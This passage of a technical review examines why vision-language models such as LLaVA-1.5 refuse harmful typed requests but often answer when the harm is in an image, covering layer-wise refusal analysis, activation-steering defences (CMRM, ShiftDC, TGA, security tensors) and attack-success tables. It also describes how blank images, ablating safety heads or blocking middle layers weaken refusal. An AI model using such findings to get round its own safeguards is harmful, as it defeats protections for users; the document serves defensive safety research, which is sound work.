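The measurement may also detect refusal at a later layer than the one where it begins. Because D depends on the ratio of probabilities, a word whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million gains log 1000, about 6.9, which is more than "Sorry" gains in the example. The formula sets no minimum probability, so noise among very rare words could hide an early rise in apologies.

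The vocabulary matrix is also better suited to late layers. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to the logit lens in general in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, measured the problem on image tokens. At early layers of the nine models they built, the logit lens gave a meaningful description of fewer than 25% of the tokens. At layers 24 and 30 of the models based on OLMo, an open language model, it did so for 60–80%. Xu and colleagues applied the matrix to the final text token, where it may work better, but it would still miss an early decision that it can't translate into words.

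### Other ways to find the layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge*, located the layers in LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision by comparing last-token activations directly, without an apology prompt or a vocabulary matrix. They used 100 pairs of harmless requests and 100 mixed pairs, each with one harmless and one malicious request, and computed the average cosine similarity for each kind of pair at each layer. If the model treats malicious requests differently at some layer, the mixed pairs should be less similar there than the harmless pairs.

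For text, the two averages separated at around layer 9. The gap was largest near layer 20 and then shrank, so the researchers place the text safety layers at roughly 9 to 20. Like a linear probe, this comparison finds a difference that may reflect only topic or vocabulary, so these may not be the layers that cause the model to refuse.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that blocking layers 12–14 in another model, Qwen2.5-VL, significantly raised the attack success rate, which also points to the middle layers. These ranges come from different models and measurements, so their overlap is only loose agreement. None of the three methods pins refusal to a single layer.

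### Reading and hiding the harmful words

Xu and colleagues next asked what the last token does in the band they had found. They had GPT-4o mark the toxic words in each caption and then measured, at each layer, how much of the last token's attention went to those words:

Rⱼ = sum of the last token's attention to the toxic words at layer j

The last token's attention over the whole text adds up to 1, so R is a share of that attention. R peaked in the band of layers where apologies began to rise. The peak ranged from less than a tenth in LLaVA-1.6 to more than half in Qwen-VL-Chat. Its height didn't match how often the models refused, since InstructBLIP had a higher peak than LLaVA-1.6 but resisted fewer captions.

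A peak in attention doesn't prove that the model uses what it attends to. The researchers therefore hid the toxic words from attention in one block of layers at a time (0–4, 5–9 and so on, up to 30–31) and measured defence success on the captions again. In all three models, refusal fell most when the block lay in the band.

The result makes sense if the last token collects the harmful content in these layers. When the words disappear only from earlier layers, the last token can still attend to them later, and by the late layers it already contains that content. This also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that harm shows up at the last word of an instruction and refusal at the final marker, since information has to move from that word to the marker.

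But hiding the words "gun" and "shoot" also removes the topic of the sentence. The same layers may be where information about the topic of any text reaches the last token, in which case the test has found where the model reads text in general, not a mechanism specific to safety. Hiding ordinary words in harmless questions and checking whether the answers suffer most at the same layers would help separate the two.

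### How similar are a picture and its caption?

To compare images with text, Xu and colleagues averaged the activations of all the image tokens at a given layer, did the same for the caption's tokens, and computed the cosine similarity between the two averages. As a reference, they used the similarity that a version of CLIP assigns to the same image and caption. In the layers where text refusal starts, the similarity was clearly lower than the CLIP score. They concluded that these layers can't extract meaning from an image as they do from text.

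The reference is not a suitable one. CLIP's training compares pictures with captions and rewards a higher cosine similarity for matching pairs than for mismatched ones. Nothing in the training of these language models sets their activations on that scale, so a value of 0.2 in CLIP and 0.2 at layer 15 mean different things. A low cosine can also coexist with complete agreement in content. Suppose that every text activation contains a large component that all texts share, every image activation contains a different one, and a third coordinate represents "gun":

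caption = (10, 0, 1)  picture = (0, 10, 1)

The cosine similarity is 1/101, or about 0.01. After subtracting the shared components, both vectors are (0, 0, 1) and the similarity is 1.

Subtracting the shared part is not always enough. Wybitul and colleagues subtracted it in Gemma 3 4B, then compared the words "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of white noise. The similarities varied widely from layer to layer and were sometimes negative. Between about layers 15 and 22, both words were closer to noise than to any photograph of fruit. Outside that range, each word was reliably more similar to photographs of its own fruit than to photographs of the other. In InternVL 3 8B, this was true in the middle layers too. Comparing matching pairs with mismatched ones at the same layer is therefore informative, but the raw similarity of matching pairs, which Xu and colleagues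 report, gives little information.

Low raw similarity between image and text tokens is also common when nothing is wrong. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports that, for ordinary photographs in a 743-billion-parameter model, the average image token and the average text token have a cosine similarity of 0.02 at the input, and half of the total rise in similarity happens by layer 12. *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024) found that similarity also rises with depth in LLaVA-1.5, especially through the middle layers. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) found that image tokens become more similar to text tokens when the two sit side by side in the input, but that they stay dissimilar at every depth when the model feeds the image in layer by layer.

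Methods that look at individual tokens or concepts find images and text much more alike than the averages suggest. Krojer and colleagues stored the activations of words from about 3 million image captions at eight layers of each language model, then looked up the nearest ones for each image token. A judge model found a meaningful match for 68% of image tokens, averaged over 15 models and all layers. For LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen2-VL 7B, the averages across layers were between 55% and 62%. Even at the input, image tokens mostly resembled the language model's middle-layer representations of words, often those from layer 8 or 16. Li, Yao and colleagues saw malicious and harmless texts separate at roughly these depths.

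Wybitul and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting from a grey image and adjusting it until its activation at a chosen layer pointed the same way as a word's. They then asked GPT-5 what the picture showed. With a hint about the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and about 70% of the seasons from images made for layer 1 of Gemma 3 4B.

So images resemble text in content at the layers where refusal of text begins, and often at earlier layers. This weakens the claim that the meaning of a picture is unavailable at those layers, but it doesn't refute the broader account. The weights that trigger refusal were trained on text, and a constant offset between image and text activations could prevent them from responding even when the content matches. Krojer and colleagues did not study how the matches they found affect a model's answers, and neither study used harmful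 pictures. Whether the meaning of an image forms too late to trigger refusal is a separate question.

Li, Yao and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by comparing mixed pairs with harmless pairs of the same kind at the same layer. They repeated the comparison with image requests in which the wording was harmless but some of the pictures were harmful. Between layers 9 and 20, where malicious texts had stood out, the mixed and harmless pairs did not differ significantly. This is better evidence than the CLIP comparison that harmful pictures fail to produce the usual response at those layers. The pictures may still have caused a small change along one important direction, which the cosine similarity of whole activations could easily miss.

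### Adding the caption back

If the wrong activations in the band cause the failure, correcting them should restore refusal. Xu and colleagues tried this by averaging the caption's activations at layer j and adding the result to every image token:

Iⱼᵏ → Iⱼᵏ + mean(Tⱼ)

where Iⱼᵏ is the activation of the k-th image token and Tⱼ is the set of the caption's activations. They applied the change to one block of layers at a time. Refusal of harmful pictures increased, and it increased most when the block lay in the band.

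The gains were partial. On the paper's plots, the best block brings defence success to about 25% in LLaVA-1.6, 10% in InstructBLIP and 20% in Qwen-VL-Chat, compared with 33%, 23% and 75% for captions, averaged over the seven categories. Qwen-VL-Chat resisted captions best but recovered the smallest share of that resistance.

The result also has two possible explanations. Adding the caption's average activation may bring the picture's activation closer to what the refusal layers can detect, as the researchers propose. But it also adds information from a harmful text, and the model may simply be refusing that text. Adding a harmless caption, or the caption of another harmful picture, would have been a useful control, but the main experiments include neither. The experiment still supports the claim about location, because the same kind of addition had less effect in other blocks.

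### Training images to match text

Xu and colleagues then trained a new model with Text-Guided Alignment (TGA), a method meant to make its image activations match those of captions from the start. They used Mistral 7B as the language model and trained it on LLaVA-1.5's data.

For every training image, the method needs two texts. LLaVA-1.5 13B writes a caption, and a search model picks the most closely related text from a store of about 1.16 million. During training, the model first processes the caption alone, and the method saves its average activation Cⱼ at each layer as a fixed target. The model then processes the retrieved text, the image and the instruction together, which gives the averages Rⱼ for the retrieved text and Iⱼ for the image. The additional training loss is

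L_guide = Σⱼ { −cos(Iⱼ, Cⱼ) + log [ 1 + exp( −( cos(Iⱼ, Cⱼ) − cos(Rⱼ, Cⱼ) ) ) ] }

with the sum running over all layers. The first term rewards similarity between image and caption. The second penalises the model when the retrieved text is closer to the caption than the image is, since the retrieved text is only partly relevant and the image should match its own caption better. Suppose that at one layer cos(I, C) is 0.2 and cos(R, C) is 0.6. The loss is −0.2 + log(1 + e^0.4), or about 0.71. If training raises cos(I, C) to 0.8, the loss falls to −0.8 + log(1 + e^−0.2), or about −0.20. The method adds this to the usual loss for predicting the next word of the answer.

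The table compares TGA with its own language model on captions, with LLaVA-1.6, and with Unlearn-FigS, a method that uses only text to make a model unlearn harmful answers.

| Defence success (%) | Mistral 7B, captions | LLaVA-1.6, pictures | Unlearn-FigS, pictures | TGA, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 27.45 | 1.05 | 8.76 | 20.65 |
| Bloody scenes | 12.31 | 0.56 | 4.27 | 9.48 |
| Insulting gestures | 43.18 | 0.78 | 16.98 | 22.73 |
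| Alcohol | 32.52 | 0.25 | 14.31 | 17.92 |
| Cigarettes | 22.57 | 0.17 | 10.10 | 17.29 |
| Guns | 52.46 | 1.95 | 21.42 | 30.83 |
| Knives | 45.91 | 1.22 | 18.55 | 29.42 |

TGA recovered between 53% and 77% of the resistance that Mistral shows to captions, depending on the category. Mistral's own weak refusal limits what any such transfer can achieve, and by this measure TGA still gave toxic answers to about 70–90% of the pictures. Its general ability was about the same as that of a LLaVA-1.5 rebuilt on Mistral. TGA scored 58.7 against 58.8 on SEED-Bench and 34.6 against 32.9 on MM-Vet, two broad tests of image understanding. On POPE, which checks whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, scores differed by at most 0.3 points.

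TGA tests the general idea that images should resemble text inside the model. Its loss covers all layers equally, so it provides little evidence about which layers matter. Comparing a version that aligned only the band with one that aligned only the other layers would have tested the specific claim about the band.

The text store complicates the researchers' description of TGA as free of safety training on images. It holds 1.153 million captions with little toxic content and 5,000 toxic texts that Vicuna 13B wrote. For a harmful image, the search may return one of these toxic texts, so the model receives harmful text alongside the image, and text-trained refusal already handles such text. When Xu and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 the retrieved text while it answered, its safety did not improve significantly, and a version of TGA without any retrieved text was still safer than LLaVA-1.5. Retrieval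 therefore can't account for the whole gain, but it did add to it, and the full system's figures depend on it.

The larger gap in the evidence is that the tests of general ability contain few photographs of guns, knives or bottles paired with ordinary questions, so a model that had learned to refuse whenever such an object appeared could still score well.

Li, Yao and colleagues trained a small set of extra input vectors, called security tensors, to make existing models refuse harmful pictures without changing any weights. The text version sits between the image tokens and the typed text, and the other version modifies the picture itself. The training set contained 400 harmful pictures paired with refusals and 400 harmless pictures with almost identically worded questions, which the model was meant to answer as before. The text version raised the refusal of harmful image requests from 25%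 to 82% in LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision and from 8% to 52% in LLaVA-1.5, while refusal of ordinary harmless requests stayed at 1.5% or lower.

When the researchers left out the 400 harmless lookalikes, both versions of the tensors made the models refuse 90–99% of those questions. The tensors had learned the wording of the requests, not the content of the pictures. They also worked less well on new kinds of harmful pictures, and LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision refused only 51–59% of them.

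With the complete training set, the tensors changed the last-token activations of harmful image requests much more than those of harmless ones. This difference grew within about layers 9 to 20, where the model already separated malicious text from harmless text. The gains were largest in LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision, which the researchers rank as having the safest language model of the three, and smallest in LLaVA-1.5, which they rank last. Both results support the idea that an image can trigger refusal learned from text, provided something in the input produces the right activations by the middle layers.

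## Does the meaning of an image form too late to trigger refusal?

There is fair evidence that the meaning of an image forms late in LLaVA-1.5 and similar models, but little evidence that this is why they fail to refuse. The best timing experiments used harmless questions, and the main study that used harmful questions produced results that timing does not predict.

The explanation depends on the language layers running once each, in order, so that no layer can use what a later one produces. Suppose the band where Xu and colleagues saw refusal of text begin is layers 12 to 16, and the image tokens for a photograph of a pipe bomb come to resemble the words "pipe bomb" only at layer 20. At layer 14, the last token gets nothing from the image that the text-trained mechanism responds to. By layer 20 the image tokens represent the harmful content, but the layers that would have acted on it have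 already run.

A rival explanation is that image tokens never take a form those layers respond to, at any depth, perhaps because a constant offset separates them from text.

Late-forming meaning can explain a failure to refuse only when the harmful content is in the image. A blank image also weakens LLaVA-1.5's refusal, but it has no meaning that could form late.

### The same task as text and as a picture

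In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) investigated why models answer questions about images less accurately than equivalent questions about text. They used harmless tasks and did not measure refusal.

The researchers wrote five tasks, each with matching text and image versions. In the counting task, the model sees either a list of objects or a picture of them and has to say how many are bananas. The other tasks covered arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene. They tested Qwen2-VL 7B, Pixtral 12B and Gemma 3 12B.

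For each version of each task, the researchers looked for a circuit, the smallest set of attention heads and neurons that preserves at least 80% of the model's performance when every other component receives its activation from a different question. They divided each circuit by position into the content (the picture or the list), the question, and the final token. Measured against randomly chosen circuits, the text and image circuits shared almost no components at the content positions, 12% at the question and 38% at the final token. Swapping the question or final-token parts between the two circuits reduced performance only slightly, but swapping the content parts reduced it to that of random components. The models therefore handle the question and produce the answer in much the same way for both versions, but process the content differently.

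To find the depth at which images come to resemble text, the researchers compared each image token with the most similar token in the matching text at the same layer, then averaged the similarities. The average rose gradually across the layers and became high only after most of the information had moved from the content to later positions. Raw similarities between image and text are hard to interpret, so the stronger evidence comes from an intervention called back-patching.

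Back-patching, which feeds a later layer's activations back into an earlier layer, comes from work on text models. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) studied questions that need two facts in sequence and found that a model may work out the first fact in layers too late to look up the second. Back-patching often produced the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues applied it to images by saving the image tokens' activations at a later layer, then running the model again with those activations in place of the originals at an earlier layer. For Pixtral on the arithmetic task, the best transfer was from around layer 37 to around layer 10.

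Accuracy on the image versions rose by 4.6 points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap to text. The gain varied widely by task. Pixtral closed 17.8 points of a 28.6-point gap in judging mood, but only 2.4 points of a 38.4-point gap in recalling facts. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, the three models gained between 3.2 and 4.6 points.

Back-patching also gives the model extra computation, which might help by itself. The researchers therefore applied it to the text versions of the tasks, where the gain was smaller than for images in about 79% of the settings. That supports the timing explanation for these tasks. But the reported gains use the best combination of layers for each model and task, which makes the method look better. Even then, about two thirds of the gap remained.

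### A safety version of the explanation

In *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) applied the timing explanation to refusal in LLaVA-1.5 7B, MiniGPT-v2 7B and Qwen-VL 7B. They distinguished three abilities and assigned each to a group of layers.

| Ability | How they located it | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety perception: identifying and rejecting harmful input | Removing attention heads one at a time and measuring how far the final-layer activations shifted | Mostly the earlier layers |
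| Semantic understanding: a rich internal representation of the input | Plotting last-token activations for harmful and harmless inputs to see where the two groups separate | Middle layers, around 15 in MiniGPT-v2 |
| Linguistic expression: turning that representation into words | Applying the logit lens to the last token and counting readable words in the top five | After layer 15 in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, after 18 in Qwen-VL |

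The evidence for the first ability is the strongest. Wang and colleagues scored the heads on 100 harmful requests that the model had refused, then discarded heads that mattered equally for 100 ordinary image questions. Removing the five highest-scoring remaining heads raised the attack success rate on previously refused requests by 59 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 67 in MiniGPT-v2.

The evidence for the second claim is weaker. The harmful inputs came from three safety benchmarks, one of which consists of text drawn in images, while the harmless inputs came from photographs, science questions and a general test of ability. The two groups may separate at layer 15 because the datasets look different. The plots also show only the last token, so they can't show when the image tokens acquire their meaning.

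Wang and colleagues then transferred information from the middle layers to the nearest safety layer before them, from layer 15 to 13 in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2 and from 18 to 17 in Qwen-VL. At every token position, they replaced the safety-layer activation s with its projection onto the middle-layer activation f:

s′ = (s·f / f·f) f

With s = (2, 2) and f = (4, 2), the dot products are s·f = 12 and f·f = 20, so s′ = (12/20) × (4, 2) = (2.4, 1.2). The result points in the same direction as f, and s affects only its length. The method is therefore close to back-patching with a rescaled copy of f, except that it also changes the text tokens.

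The last step is a linear probe, trained on 330 examples, that uses the model's output scores for the first word. If the probe predicts harm, the system refuses before the model generates an answer. This reduced LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench from 97.86% to 0.64%. Because the probe triggers the refusal, the result doesn't show that the model's own refusal recovered.

A comparison of probes is more informative about timing. The table shows the share of inputs that the probe classified correctly for LLaVA-1.5.

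| Transfer between layers | VLGuard, harmful (%) | MM-SafetyBench, harmful (%) | MM-Vet, harmless (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.19 | 97.46 | 87.50 |
| 15 to 12 | 90.31 | 99.68 | 98.00 |
| 15 to 13 | 94.38 | 99.35 | 96.00 |
| 15 to 14 | 91.56 | 99.84 | 92.00 |
| 15 to 17 | 91.54 | 99.68 | 70.67 |

Even without a transfer, the probe identified nearly all the harmful inputs in MM-SafetyBench. The large gain was on VLGuard, and a transfer from layer 15 to layer 17 produced most of it. The timing explanation wouldn't predict this gain, because moving information to a later layer doesn't make it available sooner. The forward transfer made the probe flag more harmless MM-Vet questions, so the direction of the transfer had some effect. But the projection may help mainly by making harmful and harmless inputs easier for a probe to separate.

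### Which models recognise objects late?

The closest test of whether an image's meaning forms too late concerns factual knowledge. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 vision-language models on facts about things in pictures, such as the country in which a glacier lies, and kept only the questions where the model had first identified the thing correctly. Eleven of the 14 did worse than they, or the language models they were built on, did on the same questions in text. LLaVA-1.5 7B answered 19% correctly against 30% for its language model, while Gemma 3 12B scored 40% either way.

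In the text models, early layers retrieve facts at the position of the entity's name. Venhoff and colleagues found the same early activity at the image tokens of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, but not in three LLaVA-type models. They also trained probes to identify which of 50 object classes a picture showed. Accuracy was high at every layer in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, but in the LLaVA-type models it was poor in the early layers and rose sharply from the middle layers on.

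Gemma 3 was trained on images from the start, and Qwen2.5-VL started as a text model but was then trained on more than 4 trillion tokens of mixed data. Late recognition therefore seems to result from limited image training and not to be a property of all vision-language models. However, the probes read the question tokens, so they show when an object's identity reaches the question, and the identity may form earlier in the image tokens.

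The researchers then tried to repair the LLaVA-type models, using questions that only the underlying language model had answered correctly. Inserting the language model's early-layer outputs for the entity's name recovered 35% of the lost accuracy. Inserting those outputs at random positions, as a control, recovered 16%, and back-patching the image tokens did no better, recovering 13%. The later image activations apparently didn't contain what the early layers needed, which favours the rival explanation. Alternatively, the copied activations may themselves have been too early, since in LLaVA-1.5 7B they came from layers 6 to 16.

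The meaning of an image may form too late for fact retrieval but still early enough to trigger refusal. Fact retrieval begins in the first layers, whereas LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision separates malicious from harmless text at roughly layers 9 to 20.

### Reading image tokens at each layer

Studies from 2026 that read image tokens with the logit lens also find that meaning appears late. In *Encoded but Unused* (2026), tokens from a picture of a plate decoded to nothing useful in the early layers, and to "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers on. The depth at which meaningful words appeared varied from object to object.

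*VLMs Read Aloud* (Shi, 2026) measured both when a model uses an image and when the image's tokens become readable. Shi gave Qwen3-VL-8B short passages as typed text or drawn in an image, and blocked attention from the question and answer to the passage one layer at a time. The answer used the image at layers 14 to 30 of 36 and typed text at layers 12 to 28. The drawn words became readable in the image tokens only from layer 24, and 81% of what the answer took from the image came before the words had formed.

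The timing explanation depends on this pattern, but the pattern didn't distinguish the model's correct answers from its wrong ones, since the relevant words were equally readable in the image tokens in both cases. The pattern also doesn't prevent refusal. In the ten-model test by Li, Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 95% of requests whose harmful words appeared only in the picture.

The logit lens works poorly at early layers. It also predicts the next word, which may not be the word a token represents. For an image token covering the drawn word "couch", Krojer and colleagues found that the logit lens returned "potato", while comparing the token with stored word activations returned "couch". They also found that image tokens changed very little from layer to layer, which makes it less likely that their meaning forms late. Some of the images that Wybitul and colleagues optimised to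 match a word contained the written word, even when the researchers matched it at layer 1.

*Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) compared image tokens with a set of directions for unsafe text at each layer. When an attack succeeded, the similarity stayed lower in the later layers than when the model refused, and it fell further at the final layer. If harm simply registered late, the similarity should have caught up in those layers. The result fits the rival explanation better, although it is only a correlation.

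*When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) challenges the timing explanation's other claim, that refusal is settled early. Suppressing refusal at one layer at a time had modest effects in the early layers and much larger ones in the late layers. If late layers can still change the outcome, an image whose meaning forms at layer 20 may still trigger refusal. But a change near the output has fewer layers left to dilute it, so the larger late effects don't show where refusal normally begins.

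### An experiment to separate the explanations

A direct test would use a model that refuses harmful captions but answers when it gets the matching pictures. Researchers would change only the image tokens, only in the layers where refusal of text begins, and count the model's own refusals. The two explanations predict different results:

| Change to the image tokens in the refusal layers | If meaning forms too late | If an offset keeps images unlike text |
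|---|---|---|
| Copy in the same picture's activations from later layers | Refusal rises | Little change |
| Subtract the average activation of meaningless images | Little change | Refusal rises |
| Insert activations from the caption | Refusal rises | Refusal rises |

Xu and colleagues' caption experiment resembles the last row, so its success doesn't distinguish between the two. For the second row, D'Incà and colleagues found that subtracting the average for plain coloured images made unsafe and safe pictures easier to tell apart along text refusal directions, including in Gemma 3. However, they measured the last token, not the image tokens.

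The test would need harmless pictures of similar objects, to check that the changes don't cause refusal in general, and a separate set of requests for choosing the layers. It would also need a check that back-patching itself doesn't disrupt refusal. Nikankin and colleagues found that repeating the procedure usually lowered accuracy, probably because the activations became less like those the layers normally receive. Researchers could back-patch a typed harmful request that the model already refuses. If the model stopped refusing it, a failure to restore refusal for pictures would be weak evidence about timing.

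## Does an image make a harmful request look safer to the model?

Two groups have tried to explain the effect of images, even blank ones, by tracking how they move the last-token activation. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025) found that any image moves it out of the region that text-only requests occupy, where the language model learned to refuse. Zou and colleagues argue that the image moves it towards harmless requests, so the model misjudges a harmful request as safe. In LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, the activations move that way on average. It is less clear that this movement causes the unsafe answers, because in Zou and colleagues' results ordinary pictures raise attack success only slightly, while words drawn in an image raise it much more.

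### Out of the text region

Liu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B and ShareGPT4V 7B, which all use Vicuna as their language model. The main test set, VLSafe, pairs 1,110 harmful typed requests with harmless images that aren't needed to answer them. The researchers ran each request with its own image, a blank image, a noisy version of its image, a caption in place of the image, and no image or caption. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged the answers.

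| Attack success on VLSafe (%) | Words alone | Words and caption | Own image | Blank image | Noisy image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 1.91 | 5.52 | 61.53 | 56.87 | 57.21 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.68 | 1.25 | 31.80 | 38.51 | 32.88 |
| ShareGPT4V 7B | 4.13 | 5.32 | 57.09 | 52.36 | 55.29 |

In every model, a blank image did about as much damage as a real one, so most of the effect came from having an image at all.

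Liu and colleagues then plotted the last-token activations at the top layer along the two directions in which they varied most. The text-only requests formed groups clearly separate from the requests with images. An image adds hundreds of tokens to the input, so it is unsurprising that the activations change. The plot doesn't show that this change is related to refusal.

### Pulling the activation back

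The better evidence comes from an intervention that Liu and colleagues call Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM). They assume that the activation for a typed request x with an image consists of an ideal activation h*, which contains the picture's information and has no side effects, plus some share α of the change that a meaningless image would cause:

h(x, image) = h*(x, image) + α [h(x, blank) − h(x)]

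Here h(x) is the activation for the words alone and h(x, blank) the activation with a blank or otherwise meaningless image. Solving for the ideal activation gives the correction:

h* = h(x, image) + α [h(x) − h(x, blank)]

Suppose that the activation is (−3, 0) for the words alone, (0, 2) with a blank image and (1, 4) with a photograph. The blank image has added (3, 2). With α = 1, the correction subtracts that amount from the photograph's activation and leaves (−2, 2). The result still contains the (1, 2) that the photograph added beyond what a blank image adds. (In the paper's final equation, the bracketed vector has a minus sign in front of it. Taken literally, this would push the activation further from text, so it is probably a misprint.)

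The more precise version of CMRM computes this vector separately for every request, which requires extra runs of the model. The version that needs less computation takes a set of sample requests, finds the main direction in which their difference vectors vary at each layer, and uses it for all inputs. Both versions change the last-token activation at every layer.

For LLaVA-1.5 7B, the version of CMRM that needs less compute reduced attack success on VLSafe from 61.53% to 5.41%, and the more precise version reduced it to 3.15%, about the rate for text. For ShareGPT4V, the two versions reduced it from 57.09% to 1.91% and 1.46%, respectively. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 7B on VLGuard, a safety-training dataset, did slightly better, at 0.23% to 2.03%, but CMRM changes no weights. General ability fell only slightly with CMRM. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, LLaVA-1.5 7B fell from 68.03%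 to about 66%, and the 13-billion-parameter version stayed within half a point. These tests don't measure over-refusal.

The direction also worked on different requests. Liu and colleagues computed it using only VLSafe, and it reduced LLaVA-1.5 7B's attack success rate from 21.52% to 6.06% on 330 prompts that people had written to defeat safety training. But the paper's 2024 preprint shows that a strength of α = 2 pushes activations entirely past the text region and makes the model's answers worse.

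In this comparison, correcting all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 7B worked best, with an attack success rate of 4.32%. Leaving out the last two layers raised the rate to 5.77%. Correcting only layers 5 to 24 raised it to 16.94%, so these 20 middle layers alone achieved roughly 78% of the full reduction. The range made little difference for ShareGPT4V, with a rate of 1.91% for all layers and 3.49% for layers 5 to 24. The researchers tried only ranges that included the middle layers, so it's unclear from this comparison whether the correction would work without them.

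CMRM shows that undoing the change a blank image makes is enough to restore most refusals of harmful typed requests. But the correction removes everything the blank image added, so it doesn't show which part of the change weakened refusal.

### Towards the harmless side

Zou and colleagues tried to identify that part in LLaVA-1.5 7B and MiniGPT-4 7B. They sampled 160 requests from the eight MM-SafetyBench scenarios that involve clear harm, such as illegal activity and fraud, and paired each request with three kinds of image: a generated picture, an image of the harmful phrase as text, and a combination of the two. For comparison, they also made text-image versions of 160 harmless requests from LLaVA's training data.

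In the text-only version of each request, a caption replaces the image. The vision-language model wrote this caption with the typed request in view. The image-induced shift in this study is therefore the activation with the image minus the activation with its caption.

Zou and colleagues reported that their linear probes were right about 90% of the time on text in the middle layers, but probes trained on image inputs were right only about 65% of the time.

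Accuracy fell to about 60% when the text-trained probes were applied to image inputs. The probes labelled about 95% of the harmless requests safe, but also about 70% of the harmful ones. If both groups are the same size, that gives an accuracy of (95 + 30)/2, or 62.5%, which is close to the measured figure. Most of the errors were harmful requests labelled safe, whereas random guessing would have produced both kinds of error equally often.

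The last result links the shift to whether the model refuses. At each layer, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the average image-induced shift and their text safety direction, which points towards "safe". The cosine was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. A cosine of 0.7 means that about half of the shift's squared length (0.7² = 0.49) lies along the safety direction, which is a lot for a single direction among thousands. At 0.2, the share is 4%. When the researchers added a blank image to the harmful text requests, the shift also had a positive cosine with the safety direction, and the model gave harmful answers to some of the requests.

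### Shifted, or squeezed together?

These probe results imply that images don't just move activations towards "safe" but also make harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart. If an image moved every activation by the same amount, the two groups would stay as far apart as before. A text-trained probe would fail because its threshold would be in the wrong place, but a probe trained on image inputs would find the new threshold and do as well as a probe does on text. The probe trained on image inputs reached only 65%.

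*Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) attributes weaker refusal mainly to image inputs compressing the gap between harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction. It reports that larger shifts in activations go with smaller gaps and more successful attacks, and that subtracting the estimated shift at a fixed strength restored the gap. Subtracting the same vector from every activation can't change the distances between them at that layer, but it can change the distances in later layers, which then work on activations closer to those that text produces. The study also reports that models recovered their ability to recognise harmful inputs as the corrected activations passed through the remaining layers. This would also help explain why the version of CMRM that uses one direction for all inputs restores refusal so well.

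How much the groups overlap depends on the comparison. Wang and colleagues' probe detected nearly all the harmful inputs from the same benchmark without any correction, but it may have relied on differences between the datasets other than harmfulness, such as the drawn words. Zou and colleagues also included drawn words in the harmless requests, so their test was stricter, but they held out only 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests for testing, each in several versions.

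### Removing only the safety part

CMRM subtracts the whole change that a blank image causes. Zou and colleagues wanted to keep as much of the picture's information as possible, so their method, Activation Shift Disentanglement and Calibration (ShiftDC), removes only the part of the shift that lies along s. For one request at one layer, let x_text be the last-token activation with the caption and x_image the activation with the image. The shift is

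m = x_image − x_text

The part of m that lies along s is its projection,

p = (m·s / s·s) s

and the corrected activation is

x̂ = x_image − p

Suppose a request has a text activation of (−3, 1) and an image activation of (1, 4), and the safety direction is s = (2, 0). The first coordinate is then the safety coordinate, with negative values on the harmful side. The image moves the request from −3 to 1, which is on the safe side.

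| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | (1, 4) − (−3, 1) | (4, 3) |
| Size of its safety part, in units of s | (4×2 + 3×0) / (2×2 + 0×0) | 2 |
| Safety part | 2 × (2, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Corrected activation | (1, 4) − (4, 0) | (−3, 4) |

The safety coordinate is back at −3, exactly the value it had with the caption. The second coordinate keeps the value 4 that it had with the image. This happens with any numbers, since

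x̂·s = x_image·s − (x_image − x_text)·s = x_text·s

The correction thus replaces the image's safety coordinate with the caption's, so the method depends on the caption naming the harm. Suppose the picture shows a pipe bomb, but the caption describes "a metal pipe with some wires" and gives a text activation of (2, 1). The shift is then (−1, 3), its safety part is (−1, 0), and the corrected activation is (2, 4). This puts the request further to the safe side than it was before the correction.

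Words drawn in a picture are easy to handle because the model can copy them into the caption. A photograph whose danger depends on context is harder. CMRM doesn't need a caption, but Liu and colleagues tested it only on requests with harmful text. When the harm is only in the picture, CMRM still removes the effect of having an image but adds no information about what the picture shows.

The two methods also work best on different layers. Zou and colleagues always applied ShiftDC up to layer 32 and varied the starting layer. In both models, attack success was highest when they started at the first layer and lowest when they started in the middle layers. Correcting only the last ten layers was also much worse than starting in the middle. The example run in their code release corrects layers 10 to 31 of LLaVA-1.5. CMRM worked best on all layers. This difference would make sense if the early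 layers don't yet represent harm along a clear direction, as Zou and colleagues suggest, because ShiftDC needs such a direction and CMRM doesn't.

### What ShiftDC achieved

Zou and colleagues tested ShiftDC on five models using MM-SafetyBench and compared it with ECSO, a defence that replaces the image with a caption. The original ECSO does this only when the model rates its own first answer as unsafe, but Zou and colleagues skipped that check and captioned every image. The table gives averages over all 13 scenarios.

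| Attack success (%) | Typed question, no image | Generated picture: caption instead | Picture | Picture with ShiftDC | Drawn words: caption instead | Picture | Picture with ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
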